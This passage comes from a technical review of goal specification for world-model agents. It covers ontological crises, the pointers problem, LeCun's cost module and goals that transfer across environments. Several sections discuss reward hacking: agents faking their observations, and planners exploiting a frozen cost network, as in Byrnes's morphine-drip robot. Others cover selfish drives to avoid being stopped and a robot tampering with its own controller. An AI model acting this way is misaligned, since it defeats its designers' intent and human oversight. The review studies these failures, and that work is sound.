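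| KAIROS, which learned partly from comparisons | −0.32 | −0.36 |
| Random actions | −1.29 | −1.35 |

Like Bradley–Terry rewards, these scores are only relative. Judges preferred the experts by a wide margin, but the scores don't measure how often GoUp built a good waterfall. The scores are also four years old. The 2022 agents could all navigate, thanks to a model pretrained on Minecraft videos, and agents have improved a great deal since then.

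Imitating people worked poorly on the waterfall task. According to the competition's proposal, *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021), an early baseline walked up to waterfalls but didn't usually make one, presumably because pouring water is a tiny fraction of what the recorded players do. GoUp instead scripted what its members could of each task and used machine learning for the rest, such as spotting animals. The 2021 winners took a similar approach, with a classifier trained on about 82,000 labelled images. Both teams therefore specified much of the goal by hand, even though it was supposed to be hard to specify.

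Learning from comparisons did less well. The team that came third in 2021 trained a reward model that predicted the preferred clip more than 80% of the time, but it didn't visibly improve the agent, and the team left it out. To save time, the team had generated the preferences by rule, ranking human clips above agent clips and later clips above earlier ones, so the model could have learned to tell people from agents without learning what makes a waterfall beautiful. The 2022 KAIROS entry used human comparisons and still scored slightly below the copying baseline. However, BASALT hasn't really tested ReQueST's approach. None of the prize-winning entries planned inside a world model, and each team had at most ten hours of feedback and four days of training for all four tasks.

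## Ontological crises and the pointers problem: values stated in one model and used in another

A preference over one world model's latent states, such as the one DROPJ learns, may no longer apply if the agent adopts a different model. AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have worked on a general version of this problem since about 2011.

An agent's ontology is the set of things and variables it uses to model the world. An agent whose goal refers to things in its old ontology faces an ontological crisis when it adopts a new one. Most work on these crises consists of mathematics and thought experiments, and it considers changes as drastic as a new theory of physics.

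### Translating a utility function into a new model

De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), an early treatment, considers an agent whose utility function assigns a number to each state of its model, with higher numbers for better states. Suppose an agent that learned classical physics has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms aren't basic objects and may not appear at all, so the utility function has nothing to evaluate.

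A designer could avoid the crisis by defining utility on sensor readings, as Nuijten and de Vries do. De Blanc finds this solution unsatisfactory because people care about changes in the world. A reading is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may find a way to manipulate it.

The paper instead translates the utility function, for models with a finite number of hidden states. In the old model, a table $T_0^x$ gives the probability of each next state after action $x$, and $A_0$ gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. $T_1^x$ and $A_1$ do the same for the new model. The aim is to find a third table, $\phi$, that translates each new state $s$ into probabilities over old states $s'$. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of its translations:

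$$U_1(s) = \sum_{s'} \phi(s'\mid s)\,U_0(s')$$

To find $\phi$, the procedure also needs a table $\psi$ that translates old states into new ones. With a good pair of tables, either model can simulate the other. The test for one action goes like this:

1. Take a state of the new model and translate it into the old one with $\phi$.
2. Use the old model to predict the result of the action.
3. Translate that result back with $\psi$.
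4. Compare it with what the new model predicts directly.

The procedure runs the same test in the other direction and also compares the sensor readings that the two models predict. It looks for the tables that minimise the total mismatch:

$$\sum_x D\big(T_1^x\,\|\,\psi T_0^x\phi\big) + D\big(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi\big) + \sum_x D\big(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\psi\big) + D\big(A_0\,\|\,A_1\psi\big)$$

Here $D$ adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences over all states. (The published formula has an extra table in each sensor term, which doesn't fit the sizes of the tables. This version follows the paper's description in words.)

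In De Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can move left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc ran the search ten times from random starting tables, and the best result gives the translation below. The last column applies the translation to a different goal, standing in the third of the four cells.

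| New cell | Translation | Utility, goal "right end" | Utility, goal "old cell 3" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old cell 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Old cell 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Old cell 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Old cell 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Old cell 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent should therefore still go to the right end, as most people would expect. An agent with the other goal should go to new cell 4, though someone who meant "two steps from the left end" would have wanted new cell 3.

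The translation makes some wrong predictions. If the agent moves right from new cell 2, the new model predicts that it reaches cell 3 with probability 1. Going through the old model gives cell 3 a probability of 0.28 and cell 4 a probability of 0.72, which adds $-\ln 0.283 \approx 1.26$ to the mismatch. No translation can avoid such errors entirely, because four cells can't distinguish five positions. The original goal still translates well, since the sensors identify the ends of the corridor.

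The procedure uses only the structure of the two models, so the arbitrary names of latent coordinates don't affect it. But structure doesn't always determine what a goal refers to. Suppose the old model includes a sealed box that is either full or empty, and nothing the agent can do or observe depends on which it is. Swapping "full" and "empty" in the translation leaves the mismatch unchanged, so the goal "the box is full" could just as well become "the box is empty".

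De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large models. If each model has 1,000 states, each translation table has a million entries. The paper also leaves open how to handle new sensors, time steps of different lengths and continuous models, which would include LeWorldModel.

### Matching a description to a learned model

De Blanc's translation starts from a model that the designer understands. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, considers an agent that has to learn its model from scratch. The designer can't write a utility function over the model's states because they don't exist yet. The utility function therefore contains a specification, such as a text description or a picture, which the agent later matches to a structure in its learned model.

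This is meant to prevent self-delusion, a problem Hibbard takes from Ring and Orseau, who imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent replace its own observations. Suppose an agent gets its reward through its observations and averages 0.6 out of 1 without the box. If the box exists, using it gives the agent a reward of 1 every time. Let $p$ be the agent's probability that the box exists. The expected reward is at least $p$ if the agent uses the box and at most $0.6p + (1-p)$ if it doesn't. The agent should therefore use the box once $p$ exceeds about 0.71, and exploring can raise $p$ above that threshold.

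Hibbard's first example shows how a specification could avoid this. The environment has three true-or-false variables. The agent's sensors show two of them, but the agent can replace the readings with any values. Its utility is 1 whenever one of its actions matches "the environment variable that is not observed".

The agent first spends a training period looking for the shortest model that explains its observations. The readings usually repeat a cycle of seven steps, which two true-or-false variables can't produce, so the model needs a third. The specification then matches this third variable. The cycle has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, so the agent has to watch the other two variables to keep track of the third. Faking the readings would make its estimates worse and lower its expected utility.

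In a second example, the agent has to predict a variable that takes a random value every fourth step and stays the same in between. An agent that keeps watching is right on three steps out of four and guesses on the other, for an average utility of 0.875. If it faked its readings, the average would fall to 0.5.

Hibbard acknowledges that these two examples are not a proof for agents in general. The protection also disappears in an environment without randomness. Once the agent has an accurate model of such an environment, it can predict everything without looking, so accurate readings are no use to it.

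The weak point is the matching. Hibbard assumes an algorithm for it exists but doesn't describe one. Matching "the variable that is not observed" is easy if there is exactly one such variable, but to match "John Smith is healthy", the agent has to find both John Smith and health in its model. Singh's probe for the dot's position in TwoRoom does this kind of matching on a small scale, but it needed hundreds of labelled examples.

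If nothing matches, or if several things do, the agent either fails or keeps learning in case a match turns up. Hibbard also accepts that a match may change as the model improves. Failing to find a match is at least noticeable, but a wrong match could be worse because the agent would carry on with the wrong goal, as when AXIOM gave the player's old type number to the bomber.

### Making diamonds when physics changes

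A goal can be precise and still be hard to match to an agent's world model. Yudkowsky's *Diamond maximizer* (2015) describes the problem of specifying an agent that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The agent has practically unlimited computing power, and "diamond" is defined exactly as carbon atoms each bound to four other carbon atoms.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* gives the example of programmers who know about atoms but not about their nuclei. They build an agent that considers every possible universe made of classical atoms. The agent represents each carbon atom as an object of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms bound to it. Its utility function counts the type-6 objects bound to exactly four others of type 6.

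The real universe isn't made of classical atoms, so none of the agent's hypotheses describes it directly. The hypothesis that best fits its observations is a giant computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. The agent will therefore try to make diamonds in the imaginary universe that contains this computer, and it is hard to predict what it would do in ours.

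A sensible agent would decide that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons and keep pursuing its goal. Arbital calls this step "utility rebinding" and reports that nobody had a formula for it. Some of the choices involved aren't factual. For example, a carbon-14 atom has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon and forms the same bonds, but no experiment can establish whether it should count towards the goal.

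Alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong makes a similar point in a 2022 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. A car painted a new colour is obviously still a car, but after an extreme change of ontology it may be unclear how to extend a concept.

Arbital suggests restricting the agent to hypotheses in a form people can read. A program could then search each new model for things that fit a description of diamond, such as objects bound to four similar objects in a tetrahedral arrangement. Another possibility is to define diamonds as whatever causes pictures of diamonds. Aiming at the pictures themselves would fail, since the agent could put one in front of its camera.

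Either method may find several candidates, in which case the agent should ask its programmers. But "programmer" is also a concept in the agent's ontology. If the agent defines programmers as things made of atoms and then finds only quantum fields, it has the same problem again.

A commenter on the page objects that the whole difficulty comes from the toy example. Diamonds are so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition into the agent's model by hand, which nobody would do with a realistic goal. An agent that learned what a programmer is from its observations could learn it again the same way after its model of physics changed.

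This seems right about most systems that learn from pixels, including LAGO, which could relearn its vocabulary from the same demonstrations. But relearning doesn't settle cases like carbon-14 if the demonstrations never included them. The problem can also arise well before an agent discovers new physics. According to Arbital, the agent would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds much sooner, and that would be enough to break a goal written for the old representation.

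### Values that depend on what a person cannot see

In these puzzles, one agent changes its model, but the problem also arises when a person and an AI system have different models from the start. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that human values are functions of latent variables in people's own models of the world. In statistics, a latent variable is one that is inferred rather than observed directly. Trees, other people and their happiness are all latent variables, because the eye receives only light.

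The argument is that people care about things in the world and not about their own sense data, that they infer those things with models that may be incomplete or wrong, and that they want the things themselves to be good, not just their estimates of them. For example, someone may hope that a friend who vanished ten years ago is living happily, even though they will never find out.

An AI system that tries to satisfy such values therefore needs to know what the variables in a person's model correspond to in its own model or in the world. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem and lists three ways in which a variable can fail to give the system a usable target:

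- **It may correspond to nothing.** A person may value the happiness of ghosts, which don't exist.
- **The person may never have estimated it.** People work out parts of their world model only when they need them, so someone can value the happiness of a stranger they have never thought about.
- **The person's observations may not determine it.** A smiling face may belong to someone who is miserable.

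If the system uses the person's model, it inherits the person's mistakes and may predict badly, but the things the person values may not be defined in the system's own model.

Asking people doesn't remove the dilemma. Suppose a system shows someone pictures of possible worlds and learns from their rankings, much as ReQueST learns from imagined clips. A person will rank a world low if its pictures include news reports of mass graves. But they won't notice a genocide that no picture shows, so the system may learn to prefer unreported genocides to reported ones. The system could instead ask people to rank its possible actions, but they can't foresee all the consequences. An action may not even fit into their model of the world, as genetic engineering wouldn't have fitted into a medieval person's.

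A later review of Wentworth's post, published alongside it, calls the question "important, but not that novel" and very similar to de Blanc's. De Blanc considers one agent that changes its ontology, while Wentworth considers a person and an AI system with different ontologies. The reviewer thinks the post's main omission is that people learn. A person has many hypotheses rather than one fixed model, and their values have to make sense under each.

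The reviewer sketches a solution in which the person's values refer to a loose basic model with states $S_{\text{ont}}$. Every detailed hypothesis, with states $S$, must include a map $\iota: S \to S_{\text{ont}}$ back to the basic model, and the reward for a detailed state $s$ is $r(\iota(s))$. This has the same form as de Blanc's translated utility, but de Blanc has to search for a translation after the new model arrives, whereas here every allowed hypothesis already includes one. This requirement rules out any hypothesis that contradicts the basic model, however well it predicts.

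*The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) questions whether translation is the right aim. Its example is depression, which people talk about as a single hidden cause, though many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. An AI system with the psychologists' model has no variable for depression, even if it understands the symptoms better than anyone. It shouldn't just convince people that depression has been cured, nor should it go back to the cruder single-cause model.

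The post proposes that the system should use whichever estimates people would trust to track what they care about. Patients already do something like this when they trust a good psychiatrist's judgement of their depression over their own. The proposal avoids forcing a translation between models where no good one exists, but people then need a reliable way to decide which systems to trust.

The post imagines people who base their whole morality on keeping their ancestors' spirits happy. If they learned that ghosts don't exist, they might stay honest for other reasons, drop every rule that ghosts had justified, or keep only some of the rules. They might not trust their own first reaction, so an AI system couldn't determine what they would want after careful thought just by predicting that reaction correctly.

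### Do different learners find the same things?

The hopeful reply is that many concepts are natural abstractions, patterns that almost any capable learner would discover. Wentworth gives trees as an example. Examining one tree gives information about others, so the concept helps with prediction. Even an alien with a very different model of the world could therefore recognise the pattern. If most things people value are natural abstractions, an AI system will usually have variables that correspond to them.

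Some results from world models fit this idea. Linear probes recovered object positions from both LeWorldModel and DINOv2, although the two were trained on very different images. GenRL's connector is more direct evidence because it learned to translate between two separately trained models.

This evidence mostly concerns positions and movements in simple scenes, where convergence is most expected. A probe also tests for a variable that the experimenter has already named, so a successful probe doesn't show that the model divides the world into the same things as a person does. Even in a simple game, AXIOM sometimes divided things differently, treating some recoloured objects as new types.

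What a model retains also depends on its training, as with the goal encodings trained to predict value. Two systems that learn from the same images for different purposes may therefore learn different concepts.

Large language models use words such as "tree" much as people do. This is weak evidence that independent learners would arrive at the same concepts, because the models learned from human writing. But whether an agent discovered a concept or copied it from people may not matter to someone who wants to give it a goal.

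The case for natural abstractions is therefore fairly good for physical objects and much weaker for things like depression or happiness. Even with a perfect match, a designer would still have to find the right variable in the system and make the agent pursue it, which LeWorldModel's planner often failed to do in TwoRoom.

### LeCun's fixed cost and learned critic

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes a design for a whole agent with a world model at its centre. Its goals come from a cost module, which gives each state $s$ a single number for how bad it is. The planner looks for actions whose predicted states have a low cost. The cost has two parts:

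$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\,\mathrm{IC}_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{TC}_j(s)$$

The intrinsic costs $\mathrm{IC}_i$ are built in and never change. They work like pain or hunger, and for a robot they could include a low battery or a dangerous temperature. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds violations of hard-coded rules of behaviour. The trainable costs $\mathrm{TC}_j$ form a critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic cost, much as Dreamer's critic predicts future reward. The weights $u_i$ and $v_j$ let another module change the agent's priorities from task to task. All the costs are differentiable, as LeCun noted in an April 2022 lecture, so the agent can calculate how a small change in its plan would affect them.

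LeCun keeps the intrinsic costs fixed to prevent the agent's behaviour from drifting. A fixed cost is easy to define for battery charge, because a sensor measures it directly. The paper also suggests social drives, such as finding people's praise rewarding and their pain unpleasant. No sensor measures another person's pain, so that cost has to be a function of camera images or latent states. If its input is a latent state, retraining the encoder can change what the fixed cost measures, and freezing the encoder has the same drawback as in Pepper.

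In May 2023 the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes published a detailed objection, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Its first part concerns the selfish drives. An agent that dislikes a low battery has a reason to make sure nobody can stop it from recharging, and one driven by curiosity has a reason to avoid people who would keep it at dull work. The agent may need curiosity to learn, and removing these drives wouldn't be enough anyway, because nearly any goal is easier to reach with more power and resources.

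Second, nobody knows how to write the social drives. LeCun's paper describes them in a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how to implement them. In his version, people rate frames of the robot's video from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether anyone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot. A network learns to predict the combined score, and the designers then freeze it and use it as one of the intrinsic costs.

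Suppose the robot straps people into beds and keeps them on a morphine drip, and they thank it constantly. It could get the best possible score on every question, because it has company, the people seem happy and praise it, and nobody is in pain.

Byrnes doesn't claim that the robot would necessarily do this. The more general argument is that the frozen network has to score scenes unlike any in its training, and the critic has to estimate the cost of plans unlike any in its own. Because the planner searches for low costs, it tends to find cases where the network or the critic is wrong. The robot might discover that videos with a certain odd texture score better than real happy people. False rewards cause the same problem in Dreamer, but an agent that can invent new technology has far more unfamiliar situations to choose from.

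Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists, since most people have social drives, and calls for research on how to write one. The objection applies most directly to Byrnes's reconstruction of LeCun's proposal, and LeCun may have meant something else. But any replacement would also need a way to recognise human welfare in situations its designers never foresaw.

One reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), adds an "Altruism Controller" to LeCun's design. It records how much social and selfish costs usually contribute to each kind of plan. For example, selfish costs may normally dominate when a robot decides how to move its arm, and social costs when it plans its day. If selfish costs contribute much more than usual to a plan, the agent has to reconsider it.

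The post admits that the controller could fail or that the robot could tamper with it. A commenter objects that it is unclear what code would implement the proposal. The controller also relies on the social costs being right. In the morphine example, those costs would strongly favour the plan, so the controller would not object.

LeCun has kept to the general design. In a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) presents the aim as machines that can reason and plan "yet are steerable and safe". In remarks reported by Crest Africa, he again recommends building in fixed objectives and guardrails, and gives "don't run people over" as an example. This rule is simpler than caring about human welfare, but the agent still has to recognise people in its world model, including in situations unlike its training data. Hibbard assumed an algorithm for this matching step.

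## Whether a goal must be specified again for each environment

A goal can go wrong when an agent's model changes, as in an ontological crisis, but also when the model stays the same and the surroundings change. Suppose a robot has learned to put cups away in one kitchen, and its owner takes it to another. The learning procedure, the trained encoder and latent dynamics, and the goal could each carry over to the new kitchen.

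The learning procedure is the easiest part to reuse in a new environment. DreamerV3 used the same settings on more than 150 tasks, but it trained a new world model for each one and received that task's reward throughout training. An encoder can also be reused if it learned from varied enough images, which is why DINO-WM and LAGO can use DINOv2 without retraining it. Latent dynamics are harder to reuse because they include facts about one place, such as where the walls are. The sentence "cups go in the cupboard" can be reused as a goal in another kitchen, but it may not specify which cupboard to use if that kitchen has several.

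### What each kind of goal needs in a new place

| Form of goal | What has to be redone | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rule | The program that computes the reward, then the reward head and the policy | The new environment may lack the variable that the rule reads |
| Latent target | The target, from new images or demonstrations | It describes situations in the old environment, in one encoder's coordinates |
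| Goal image | The picture | It shows the old room and the old objects |
| Text | The link from words to latent states, for anything unfamiliar | The demonstrations may not have shown the new objects |
| Reward learned from people | Some of the judgements | The reward model is unreliable on scenes unlike those that people judged |

A small change may not require all of this. The contrastive agent, for instance, coped with a goal image that had the wrong background. How much detail the goal contains also matters. If someone added a wall to the three-by-three grid of *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, a preference for the bottom right cell would still be correct, but a preference that marks out a route would be wrong if the wall blocked it.

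### LEXA in four environments at once

Mendonca and colleagues normally trained a new LEXA agent for each environment, but they also trained a single agent across four. With temporal distance as its reward, this agent made progress on the kitchen tasks, on reaching, on picking and placing blocks, and on the two-legged robot's poses. DDL, the strongest earlier method when each environment had its own agent, mainly managed reaching and the two-legged robot's poses.

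One agent can reach goals in several very different environments. But LEXA had practised in all of them, so the test doesn't show that it could reach goals in a new one. Each task also still needed its own goal image. Specifying a goal includes choosing a measure of closeness to it, and a shared agent has to use the same measure everywhere, even though cosine similarity had worked better for the walking robots and temporal distance for the kitchen.

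A goal image can sometimes replace a reward function. Mendonca and colleagues made images to match the reward functions of seven standard control tasks, such as standing and balancing. On the task of making a two-legged robot stand, their agent LEXA scored 957 without receiving the reward, while an agent trained on the reward scored 968. This works because a single image can show a robot standing, but it couldn't show how fast a robot should run.

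### A cost learned with the wall in one place

Mylonas and Spyropoulos tested whether a learned cost function still works after the environment changes. They trained their adapter in a single DotWall layout, then froze it and moved the wall 6 units to either side and the doorway 8 units up or down. This gave four new layouts with four new goals in each, for a total of 16 cases.

For each case, the researchers drew the ball at 688 positions and compared the cost of each picture with the length of the shortest route to the goal. A pair of positions is in the right order if the one with the shorter route also has the lower cost.

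| Measure | Ordinary latent distance | With the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the right order | 71.9% | 85.8% |
| Pairs in the right order, positions across the wall from the goal | 48.5% | 77.1% |
| Steps near the doorway that shorten the route but raise the cost | 39.2% | 15.6% |

Ordinary latent distance did no better than chance for positions across the wall from the goal. The adapter improved the overall ordering in all 16 cases, so it can't simply have memorised which positions were good in the original layout. It adjusts the vector for each image patch separately, so any information it uses about the wall must already be in the frozen encoder's features. Relying on those features probably helps it work when the wall moves.

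However, this experiment tested only the cost function. Every picture came from the simulator, while a planner has to score predicted latent states. The world model used for the main planning results was trained with the wall in one place, so in a new layout it might predict that the ball can pass through the old doorway, which is now solid wall. Planning reliably in new layouts would probably require a world model trained on many layouts. For PointMaze, whose layout is quite different, the researchers trained a new world model and a new adapter.

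### A robot arm in two unfamiliar laboratories

V-JEPA 2-AC is a stronger test because both the encoder and the dynamics model had to work in a new environment. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes an encoder that was pretrained on video and then frozen, and a dynamics model of about 300 million parameters trained on top of it. The dynamics model learned from less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings from the public Droid dataset, without rewards or task labels.

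The researchers then ran the same weights on arms in two laboratories that don't appear in Droid. The planner searched for actions whose predicted result was close to the encoded goal image. They compared the planner with Octo, a policy they trained, also with goal images, to copy the actions in Droid. Each laboratory figure comes from ten trials.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC, first laboratory | V-JEPA 2-AC, second laboratory | Octo, average of both |
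|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 70% | 60% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 90% | 60% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Pick and place a cup | 80% | 80% | 15% |
| Pick and place a box | 80% | 50% | 10% |

An encoder and a dynamics model can both work in a new room without retraining, at least with the same kind of arm. The goals didn't carry over in the same way, because someone had to supply pictures for the tasks. Picking and placing an object took three pictures: the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. The researchers also set the planner to aim at these pictures for 4, 10 and 4 steps, respectively. Anyone who moved this robot to another kitchen would have to set up and photograph each stage of the job there.

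The researchers also had to try several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked for all their experiments. The dynamics model receives each movement in the robot's own coordinates, but it must infer from the image which way those directions point. If the robot's base is out of view, the image may not be enough to tell. In one reaching test, the correct movement was 10 cm, but the planner's cost was lowest at about 5 cm in the same direction. Replanning after every step can make up for such an error, but it wouldn't help if the model had the direction wrong.

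*RoboJEPA* (2026) trains larger dynamics models on more robot data, using a frozen V-JEPA encoder. At test time, its planner still compares predictions with a goal image. Scaling up the world model makes its predictions more general but doesn't remove the need for a new goal image for each environment.

### Reward models for any robot

A general-purpose reward model might remove the need to specify a goal again for each environment. Such a model takes a video and an instruction and estimates how much of the task the robot has completed, so the person supplies only a sentence. *Robometer* (2026) trains one to estimate progress frame by frame and to compare whole recordings, and tests it on tasks and robots that were absent from its training data.

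*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) combines a world model that isn't tied to one task with a general vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, which supplies the reward. The paper uses Robometer as an upper bound on reward quality. A reward model fine-tuned on one example from the target environment did so badly that the researchers left it out of their large-scale test. Fine-tuning on a little data from the target environment can therefore be less useful than broad training.

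But accuracy varies a lot between settings. Lee and colleagues' RoboReward 8B had an average error of 0.67 points, but its error was 1.39 on recordings of a two-armed robot from the University of Tokyo and 0.89 on a set from Stanford, where it ranked eighth of 22 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on the Stanford set, with an error of about 0.50, although its overall error was larger than RoboReward's. Someone who picks a judge by its average score could therefore get one that works poorly for their own robot.

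Reward methods can also misjudge unfamiliar tasks. One test in *D&A* uses the instruction "hit the enter key", where the only sign of success is a slight change on a computer screen. Robometer gave a successful attempt and a similar-looking failure nearly the same reward, and three methods that use vision-language models without further training scored both attempts highly. D&A, which separates describing a video from assessing it, followed the whole attempt and distinguished the success from the failure.

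In LAGO's grid world, the reward model LIV guided planning much more successfully after fine-tuning on demonstrations from that environment. Barbeau and colleagues used 10,000 labelled demonstrations, whereas the other study used a single example, which failed to help. Both results suggest that a general model needs either very broad training or a fair amount of data from the environment where it will be used.

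### Rewards that depend on the old dynamics

A learned reward can fail even if every object in the new environment looks familiar, because it may depend on where actions used to lead. Potential-based shaping shows how this happens. It is a way to add small rewards for progress without changing which behaviour is best. (It differs from the goal shaping in the grid world, which marked out a route.) The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. For a move from $s$ to $s'$, the agent gets a bonus of

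$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode of $T$ steps, the bonuses in the middle cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If every plan starts in the same state and the potential is zero where the episode ends, the bonuses add the same amount to every plan, so the best plan stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this holds for any dynamics. But the guarantee holds only if the bonus is computed from the state the agent actually reaches.

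Suppose a robot can reach its goal in two moves over a bridge or in three by road, and each move gives a reward of −1, so the totals are −2 and −3. Let the potential be minus the number of moves remaining, and let $\gamma = 1$. Each move over the bridge brings the robot one move closer to the goal, so its shaped reward is $-1+1=0$. The first move along the road still leaves two moves to go, so its shaped reward is −1, and the other two get 0. The totals become 0 and −1, so the bridge's total is still higher by 1.

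Suppose a network has learned these shaped rewards as a function of the state and the action, so it gives 0 for "cross the bridge". Then someone closes the bridge. A robot that tries to cross stays where it is, but the network still gives 0 for every attempt. Pushing against the barrier forever therefore gives a total reward of 0, which is higher than the −1 for taking the road. The original rule would give −1 for each failed attempt, and so would shaping based on the state the robot reaches. With either of those, the robot would take the road.

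Human comparisons collected before the closure couldn't have exposed the problem. If two clips start at the same place and both end at the goal, shaping adds the same amount to both totals, which cancels out in the Bradley–Terry model. The original and shaped rewards would therefore fit the comparisons equally well.

LEXA's temporal distance has a similar weakness, because the number of steps to a goal depends on which routes were open when the network trained. An outdated distance might slow learning but wouldn't change the best behaviour if it were only a potential added to a reward for reaching the goal. But LEXA and several later planners use it as the whole reward or cost, so an outdated estimate could lead the agent to the closed bridge and keep it there. A reward that depends only on the outcome, such as being at the goal, avoids this problem, though the policy trained on it would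 still need to learn the new route.

### ARC-AGI-3, where the agent has to find the goal

In some environments an agent can work out the goal itself. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover how each game works and what counts as winning. At each turn, the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and a list of allowed actions. It gets no list of objects and no rewards for partial progress within a level. *Schema* (2026) lists 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for official tests and 55 private ones for a competition.

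The score compares the agent with people playing for the first time. Later levels count more, and the score for a level depends on the square of the ratio between the human's number of actions and the agent's. Suppose a game has three levels, with weights 1, 2 and 3. The agent completes the first in 20 actions, where the human baseline is 10, and the second in 20, which matches the baseline. It never completes the third. Its score is

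$$\frac{1\times(10/20)^2 + 2\times 1 + 3\times 0}{1+2+3} = 37.5\%$$

Extra speed can raise a level's contribution by at most 15%, and can't make up for levels the agent didn't finish.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly during 2026. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reports that the best model scored 0.51% on the semi-private games in March and that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. With a harness that preserves its reasoning between turns, the model scored 99.9% and needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was the first model to reach 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3,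 mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026).

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the harness for the near-perfect September score. The harness clearly matters, since an agent that loses its reasoning has to work out the rules and the goal again. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar change for GPT-5.6, and tripling that model's scores would still leave them far below 99.9%, so the newer model must have contributed a good deal too.

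The successful agents build a world model, though not a latent one. Zeng, Wang and colleagues built Schema, a system in which a language model decides which parts of the grid are objects, writes the game's rules as a program, checks the program against what has happened so far and uses it to plan. Schema raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.33% to 95.35%, with a second attempt at games where the first went badly. GPT-6 Astra did something similar without being told to, inventing its own shorthand for the state of the game. An agent with such a model can write the goal as a condition on named variables, as the designer did in the grid world.

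Smaller systems can also do much of this. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the offline competition scored 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard with an open-weight model on one graphics card. The entry doesn't train on the test games, but tries a few actions at a time and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the ideas it has ruled out.

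### Can pretraining replace a new specification?

These results are the best evidence that large pretrained models will make it unnecessary to specify goals again for each environment. A person who walks into an unfamiliar kitchen doesn't need a new definition of "put the cup in the cupboard", and a model that has learned from enough kitchens may not need one either. The best score on ARC-AGI-3, whose games are designed to be unlike one another, rose from almost nothing to 100% in eight months. The weak results of today's robot judges may therefore be a poor predictor of next year's.

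*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) presents DreamZero, which controls a robot by generating a video of what should happen together with the actions to bring it about. The paper reports that DreamZero completed an average of 39.5% of the work on ten tasks absent from its pretraining, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, compared with 16.3% for pretrained policies that map images and instructions straight to actions. The researchers also tried more than 100 other tasks just by typing an instruction. On a different robot, however, DreamZero fully completed only 22.5% of its trials on unseen tasks.

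The best argument for specifying a goal again in each environment applies however capable the model is. Two people with identical kitchens might both tell a robot to "put the cups away", though one keeps cups above the sink and the other keeps them by the door. If the robot receives the same images and words in both homes, it has no basis for behaving differently, so it will get at least one of them wrong. More pretraining could improve its guess about where most people keep cups, but it couldn't reveal what a particular owner prefers.

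ARC-AGI-3 doesn't resolve this objection, because its designers built a winning condition into every game and the agent finds out when it has completed a level. An agent putting away cups in a kitchen gets no such signal when they are in the right place. It would have to learn where they go from the owner, or from signs of what the owner wants, such as the cups already on a shelf.

Recognising cups, cupboards and finished tasks now requires reward programs or thousands of labelled demonstrations. Pretraining will probably replace most of this work. The agent will still need some information about what people want in each new environment. In the second kitchen, it might ask one question about which cupboard to use.
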